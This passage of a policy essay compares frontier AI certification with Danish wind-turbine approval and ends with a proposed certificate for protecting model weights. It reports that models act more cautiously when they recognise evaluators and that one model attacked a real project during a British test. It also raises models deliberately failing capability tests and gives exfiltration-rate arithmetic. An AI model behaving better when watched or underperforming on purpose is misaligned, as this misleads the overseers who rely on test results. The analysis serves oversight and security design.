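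A safety case is therefore a way of organising measurements and cannot replace them. A well-built argument may even hide poor tests. Who writes the case is also a long-standing worry. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, largely because the people who prepared and checked it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that wants to launch a model soon has a stronger reason to assume that the model is safe.

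There is also no agreed answer to how safe is safe enough. Sørensen and Toft could derive the safety factors for turbines from an annual failure probability of 5 in 10,000 because they counted only money. Nobody has published a comparable figure that developers and governments both accept for an AI model that might help someone attack a hospital, and it would be hard to show that a model met one.

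### Standards in progress

NIST has mostly worked on methods and has not set pass marks. Its voluntary 2023 risk framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and a 2024 supplement lists 12 risks of generative AI with about 200 possible actions. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on automated benchmarks of language models, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The Institute for Security and Technology points to NIST's 2026 work on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

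Guidance on reporting could help, because much of the confusion described above comes from reports that leave out the time limit, the tools or the number of attempts. Two laboratories that stated all of these could at least find out why their results differed. Early turbine testers in Denmark similarly had to agree on averaging periods and where to put the measuring mast before anyone could compare power curves.

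International standards are further along for organisations than for models. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditors can use it to assess those bodies. No equivalent exists for bodies that would certify a frontier model. The European Commission asked standards bodies to write standards to accompany the AI Act, but the request concerned high-risk uses such as recruitment, and the work has run late.

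Developers are also proposing measures. Besides the exchange about loss, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these. Like ISO/IEC 42001, they describe the company more than any one model, but they are numerical, and other companies could publish the same measures.

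### What testers can already repeat

Several measurements give much the same answer when somebody competent repeats them, provided that the right things stay fixed.

| Measurement | Example | What has to stay fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a cyber range | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs | Network, tools, time limit, starting access | Success against live defenders |
| Cost of succeeding | $168, the median for the same model | The same, plus the price of the model | What a patient attacker would achieve |
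| Refusal of harmful requests | Astra, 91.5% | The set of jailbreaks | Jailbreaks nobody has found |
| Conduct in a scenario | Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs | The scenario and its wording | Conduct when the model thinks it is not in a test |
| Pretraining loss | Nearly equal for three Claude Sonnet models | The text | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Training compute | Under 10²⁶ for most 2026 Claude models | The rules for counting | How well the developer used it |

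Testers should also use ordinary statistics to report how far chance could have affected a result. Mythos 5's 9 runs in 43 come to 21 per cent, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. On "The Last Ones", the improvement was from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10. If the two versions had been equally good, each succeeding about half the time, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur in about a quarter of such comparisons.

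More runs would fix this, and they are affordable when testing capabilities. With 100 runs of each version, a difference between 30 and 60 per cent would be beyond reasonable doubt. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about 17,000 dollars, a small fraction of the 300,000 that Brundage and colleagues expect even a limited audit to cost.

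## Could AI certification follow the Danish sequence?

Risø began approving turbines when its own staff's manual had no method for gusts, alternating loads or flutter, so gaps in AI testing do not rule out a similar start for AI certification. The argument from precedent still depends on all four of its premises, which concern the order of events in Denmark, whether that order helped, how far AI has developed, and whether the conditions in Denmark also exist for AI.

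### How well the premises hold

The claim about the order of events is the best supported, since Risø had been approving turbines for almost twelve years when classification societies joined the Danish scheme. The claim concerns who judged the turbines, so it holds even if private people did the most important safety work. Grove-Nielsen and Jørgensen tested the blade-tip brake nine months before the first approval, but Risø could require good brakes without having invented them. Outside testing of AI also began privately. A nonprofit tested GPT-4 before Britain had an institute to do so.

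The evidence that this order helped is fair for the whole Danish arrangement but weak for approval alone, because nobody can separate the effect of approval from the effects of heavy construction, shared blades and pressure from owners. An advocate can reasonably reply that AI could copy the whole arrangement, but that makes the precedent harder to follow. A government that only founded a test station would be copying the part whose separate effect is least certain.

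Whether AI is at a comparable stage depends on the property being tested. Risø's engineers did not know how long a blade would last, but they could recognize a broken one and had sixty-year-old physics to start from. Testers of a model's ability to break into networks also have a clear outcome to look for, because a break-in either happens or it doesn't. Testing of a model's tendencies, such as whether it will deceive its user, is at an earlier stage than Danish turbine testing was in 1979. Frontier AI also already has a mass market, whereas the first approved turbines went to a few farmers and householders.

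Most of the disagreement should therefore be about the conditions: a skilled laboratory with access to the products, makers with a reason to submit them, and something measurable that is relevant to safety.

### The Danish stages and their AI counterparts

| Danish stage | AI in December 2026 | What is missing | What could stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test station, 1978 | CAISI in the US, AISI in Britain | A duty to submit models; open results | Access fixed by law; public reports |
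| Money tied to approval, 1979 | Little | A reward that only assessed models earn | Government purchasing, perhaps insurance |
| Published failure data, from 1978 | Incident reports to state authorities | Public figures and a count of uses | Monthly summaries; customers' own logs |
| National rules, 1991 | State laws on audits; federal bills | Power to refuse a release | Purchasing rules first, licences later |
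| International standards, 1994 | ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations | A standard for testing a model | Fixed reporting rules with changing tests |
| Commercial certifiers, 1990s | Management-system auditors, evaluators under contract | Criteria, and someone to accredit against them | California's IVOs, if good criteria emerge |

The public test stations are the stage closest to completion for AI. In July 2026 NIST introduced an AI Technology Evaluation that will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). If those data stay out of developers' training sets, models will be less likely to have seen the test. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark from a government partnership that should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*,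 2026).

Openness is the weaker part. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over how little they had revealed about their testing of frontier models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then released 132 pages of records, which the AI critic Marcus thought revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Some of this secrecy protects the tests. But Risø's results were open, so turbine manufacturers could learn from faults found in each other's machines. A laboratory that keeps its results secret can still warn its government, but the rest of the industry can't learn from what it finds.

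Failure data are further behind. In Illinois, a frontier developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert a law enforcement or safety authority if someone is in imminent danger. California allows 15 days for ordinary reports, according to Skadden. These reports go to officials, whereas the Danish figures were published in the owners' magazine. The AI reports also lack a denominator, such as the number of tasks performed, so they can't be used to calculate failure rates.

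A state agency could publish monthly incident counts by developer and type, with the rough number of tasks. Developers would fairly object that this would penalize whoever looks hardest for faults. Denmark avoided this problem because turbine owners read the meters, so makers could not choose what to count. The closest equivalent for AI is a business customer that runs a model in its own systems and keeps its own logs. An association of such customers could collect fault reports, as the turbine owners did, without waiting for a law.

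The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the association of large developers, wants evaluation science, good practice and tools to advance in parallel with longer-term standards, which resembles what happened in Denmark in the 1980s. The market for private assessors is small, and the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, groups the market's problems under quality, skills, access to information and innovation. At a discussion recorded in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Conrad Stosz of Transluce was optimistic that companies would respond quickly if assessors could "clearly identify what it means to be safe". That condition is hard to meet, and having more assessors would not be enough to meet it.

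### What could replace the subsidy

Danish makers submitted their turbines because approval was worth a large part of the price to their customers. A developer has a similar reason if

V > A + D

where V is what approval earns, A is the cost of the assessment and D is the cost of any delay. Suppose, with round figures for illustration, that a company earns 20 billion dollars a year and sells 2 per cent of its output to public bodies that buy only assessed models. V is then 400 million dollars a year. An assessment costing a few million hardly matters. But if each new model raises revenue by a tenth, a month's delay costs about 167 million. One delayed release a year is worth it and three are not. The speed of an assessment would thus matter much more than its fee.

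Government purchasing is the nearest equivalent to the Danish grant. A ministry can decline to buy a model on sound engineering judgement, as the Danish state could decline to subsidise a turbine, without having to prove that the model is too dangerous for anyone to sell. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. But a purchasing rule would reach fewer buyers than the Danish grant, which was open to every private buyer. Developers could still sell unassessed models outside government.

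**Insurance** would reach further if the law required it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability cover, so that the companies judging the risk would lose their own money if they judged badly. Leaving out the insurer's costs, a certificate that lowers the yearly chance of a claim from p₁ to p₂ is worth

(p₁ − p₂) × L

where L is the size of the claim. With a claim of 1 billion dollars and a fall from 1 per cent to half a per cent, that comes to 5 million dollars a year. But insurers have little record from which to estimate either probability. They also ignore losses above the limit of the policy, so an insurer covering 1 billion dollars has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs 2 billion or 50. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms best.

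California nearly adopted liability protection as its version of the subsidy. According to the bill's legislative history, an early draft of SB 813 let the attorney general designate private certifiers and gave developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final act, an audit is only relevant evidence. Connecticut's new AI law sets up a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully shielding them.

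Even without such laws, a recognised standard has some legal force. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just common practice, and cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that ignored a sensible AI standard might also be found negligent. The paper suggests federal certification modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of nuclear operators, though it notes that a cap does not limit the harm itself.

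Liability protection differs from a subsidy in who loses when a certifier makes a mistake. When Risø approved a bad turbine, the state lost a grant, but if a certificate for a bad AI model blocks a lawsuit, the injured person loses the claim. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies on liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, to give developers' other obligations consequences. I would not give up that liability for a certificate that isn't based on a settled test.

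**Licences** are the strongest incentive, because without one a developer has nothing to sell. Denmark made approval a general condition for putting up a turbine only about twelve years after the first approvals. The institute's paper points out that a check before release binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. A rough calculation suggests how much capacity that is. Five developers with four major releases a year make 20 assessments. If each takes one team six weeks, the agency needs

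20 × 6 / 48 = 2.5 teams

in a working year of 48 weeks, and ten teams if each assessment takes 24 weeks. A government could afford either. Recruiting people who are good enough would be harder, and so would deciding what counts as a pass. A licence without a pass mark leaves the decision to an official's discretion, which could be too lax or too strict. Purchasing rules are a safer beginning because a wrong refusal costs a developer one customer and not the whole market.

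### Where turbines and models differ

The most serious difference is in how people learn from failure. Turbines broke often, one at a time and in plain view, and Risø improved its criteria by examining the pieces. The AI failures that people fear most may be rare but widespread. Suppose that ten frontier models are in use for ten years without a catastrophe. By the same 3/n rule as for test runs without a failure, those 100 model-years are consistent with a rate of up to 3 per cent per model per year. At that rate, ten models would cause a catastrophe about every three years, so a decade without one would not show that the models were safe enough.

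Certifiers can learn about large failures from smaller ones if both have the same causes. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test, researchers could replay the scenario and study it, much as Risø studied a cracked blade. Copies of a model share every fault, so a bad release can reach all its users in a day, but a developer that controls the model can also correct all copies at once, which no turbine maker could do. The Danish way of learning from failures should therefore transfer reasonably well to ordinary faults. It doesn't transfer to catastrophic ones, because a certifier would need evidence from tests and safeguards before any accident.

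AI models, unlike wind, may also respond to who is measuring them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied whom they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length and more critically. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer show this. An assessor whom the model can identify could therefore see slightly better behaviour than an ordinary customer does.

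Attackers adapt too, and they can use a public list of the defences an assessor checked to decide which attacks to skip. Such adaptation is a strong objection to certifying a model's tendencies. The objection is much weaker for capabilities, unless a model fails on purpose, and weaker still for properties of a building or a computer system.

Danish turbine makers with one or two engineers depended on the laboratory's knowledge, whereas a few very large AI developers know far more about their own models than the small public institutes do. Bloch and colleagues found that Danish turbine makers, too, became less dependent on universities over the past twenty years as their research departments grew, but by then certification was well established. In AI, the large firms are already in place before certification begins, so a public laboratory can't count on developers needing its advice and has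 to get access through a law or a contract.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which is a demanding standard for a public institute. Chiodo also worries that auditors who share an office and go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Risø's engineers were at least as close to the turbine makers, but turbine owners published figures that would have exposed any favouritism. Assessors embedded in AI companies need a similar outside check.

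Models also change after release. Danish law requires a supplementary certificate for a modified turbine, but an AI developer may adjust its model, filters and tools many times a year. New frontier models now appear within months of each other, whereas the IEC committee took over six years to get from its first meeting to its first design standard. Standards bodies could reduce this mismatch by fixing only the parts of testing that change slowly, such as how testers choose a time limit, what tools they give the model and what they must report. A public laboratory could then replace the test itself whenever models become too capable for it. I think speed is a smaller obstacle than the lack of visible failures, since more money and staff can speed up a committee's work.

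### Have California and Illinois reversed the order?

Both states call for private assessors before anyone has agreed on tests for models. The Danish subsidy also came before the load paradigm, the written recommendations and the standards, and the demand it created helped produce them.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's frontier AI law, makes the same case for AI. It concedes that no authoritative standard exists for judging whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. It argues that regulators should write minimum criteria, but that the law has to require third-party assessment first. I find this persuasive but incomplete. Starting in 2028, an auditor in Illinois who must sign a report will want written criteria to point to if somebody sues.

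The two states did depart from the Danish order in another way, by leaving out the public examiner. In Denmark, all turbine failures were reported to one office, whose staff could recognise a cracked hub as a fault they had seen before. Private assessors working under confidentiality agreements could each find the same weakness in different companies and never learn that it was common. The essay on New York's law proposes banning agreements that keep findings from regulators, which would help if the regulator has staff who can use those findings.

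A law can also create demand for the wrong kind of assessment. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Illinois runs a similar risk. Its auditors will check whether companies follow their own frameworks, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) stresses, so the law will probably do more to improve standards for auditing companies than to improve tests of models.

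### Proposals for a public layer

Several proposals would put a public body between the developer and its assessor. The most developed, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), is for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, charge a fee to developers that opted in, and choose which auditor examined which company. The developer would still pay, but no auditor could win or lose a client by being lenient or strict.

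The proposal keeps private auditors because, the Federation argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It says Congress should therefore have agencies oversee private auditors rather than rely on the agencies as neutral examiners. Risø did not face this problem, and turbine makers and owners trusted it partly because they saw it as independent.

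The cost of audits looks manageable. Twenty limited audits a year, at the 300,000 to 600,000 dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimate for one, would cost 6 to 12 million dollars, or 1.2 to 2.4 million for each of five developers. But joining the clearinghouse is voluntary, and a developer that expects a bad report has no reason to join. Denmark's scheme was also voluntary, but a turbine maker that stayed out lost its subsidised customers. The clearinghouse would need to be paired with a purchasing rule or something equally valuable to developers.

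| Proposal | Who assesses | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Accredited private auditors | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in |
| Licensed verifiers | Competing private bodies | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Mandatory insurance (AI Frontiers) | Insurers | The developer picks an insurer | The developer, through premiums |
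| Government testing | A public agency | Nobody has to choose | Probably taxpayers |

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for licensed verifiers. Government would set the required outcomes, and verifiers would compete to check whether developers meet them. The advantage is that verifiers can update their methods faster than an agency can write rules. But competition for developers' business could reward the least demanding verifier. Turbine certifiers could face the same pressure, but they have to work to common IEC standards. Until AI has such standards, a verifier can be lenient by choosing an easy test.

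For now, government testing is closest to what Denmark did. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private market. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* favours institutions with a record of serving the public interest, and suggests pairing RAND, a research organisation used to classified work, with a civil rights group. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors sharing costs.

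The Trump administration has considered creating a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers. The new body would vet AI models with industry input and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Technology leaders had complained that recent government moves to slow model releases were ad hoc.

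The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) lists eight factors it considers necessary for outside assessment to work, and its warnings are a useful test of all these schemes. It warns that a badly designed scheme may overlook the main ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Assigning auditors neutrally helps with the last problem but not the other two, because an impartial auditor who is asked too narrow a question will still miss those harms. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, does not cover a model that gives thousands of patients slightly wrong advice.

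The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) wrote that checks against a defined benchmark can lead directly to action, such as barring a product from the market, while open investigation of a harm can show where established methods fall short. Risø did both, because the engineers who approved turbines also investigated breakdowns. A public layer of AI certification should have staff for both jobs, or its approval checks will not keep up with new faults.

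### A first certificate: protecting model weights

A sensible first certificate would cover something narrow whose failure is easy to define. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a good candidate. Protection fails if someone copies the weights, and the result hardly depends on how the model behaves when it detects a test. The public also has a stake, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards. From 2028, the Illinois act will require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a required level of security.

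RAND has a scale for this. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), define five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

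Suppose a public laboratory offers a certificate at level 3, where the attackers are equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million dollars. The designer knows from this level what the system has to withstand, as a turbine designer does from a wind class.

The assessment could follow the modules of a turbine type certificate. The developer would first list every copy of the weights and everyone with access to them, including AI agents that work on its systems. The assessors would then compare the design with known controls. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting the weights, restricting access by role and keeping the files on secure servers instead of local devices. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has audit guidelines for model providers that cover management sign-off, staff training logs and policies on retraining.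 The Alliance's checks are useful but mostly concern paperwork, so the laboratory would also have to attack the system.

Some of the protection can be put into figures. If the weights take up S bytes and the servers let out at most b bytes a day of traffic that nobody has approved, a thief needs

t = S / b

days to remove them. For weights of 2 terabytes and a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, that is 200 days. A thief who compresses the file to a quarter of its size needs 50. If the company reliably notices and stops a leak within five days, it has a margin of ten, which does the same job as the safety factor on a tower. (The sizes are invented, but a developer would know its own.)

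Testers can check whether an alarm reliably detects theft by planting a dummy file and trying to smuggle it out. If the alarm sounds in all of ten independent attempts, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 26 per cent of such attempts, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Thirty successful detections in thirty attempts would lower that limit to about 10 per cent. These tests partly make up for the lack of failure data, which arises because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

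There is no market price for such a certificate. Ten professionals working for three months at $25,000 a month each would cost $750,000. If the review of documents and systems costs as much as a limited audit, the total is between $1.05 million and $1.35 million, roughly the maximum fine in Illinois for a first violation. Testing at level 4 would mean imitating a much larger operation, perhaps a hundred people working for a year, so an assessor would have to rely mainly on examining the design.

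The certificate would not cover how the model behaves, what customers do with it, or attacks by the most capable states, which probably worry governments most. It would also not cover the ideas behind the model, which, according to a later RAND report, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and are far harder to contain than weights. A developer that published its weights would have nothing to certify. The certificate would have to state these limits plainly, or customers would read "certified" as "safe".

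I would let the certificate last a year at most. It should lapse earlier if the developer moves the weights to a new data centre, widens access or suffers a breach, or if attackers gain a substantially better tool. A smaller supplementary check could add a new model to the same certified systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt on Britain's hardest test network was 168 dollars, so a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. The ten professionals at level 3 can therefore do much more than they could when RAND defined the level. The testers would have to use the strongest available models and repeat the attack when a stronger one appears.

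A turbine may stay up after its type certificate expires. An AI developer, however, would have to keep the protection of its model weights certified until it deletes them or they are no longer worth stealing, because no one can recall a stolen copy.
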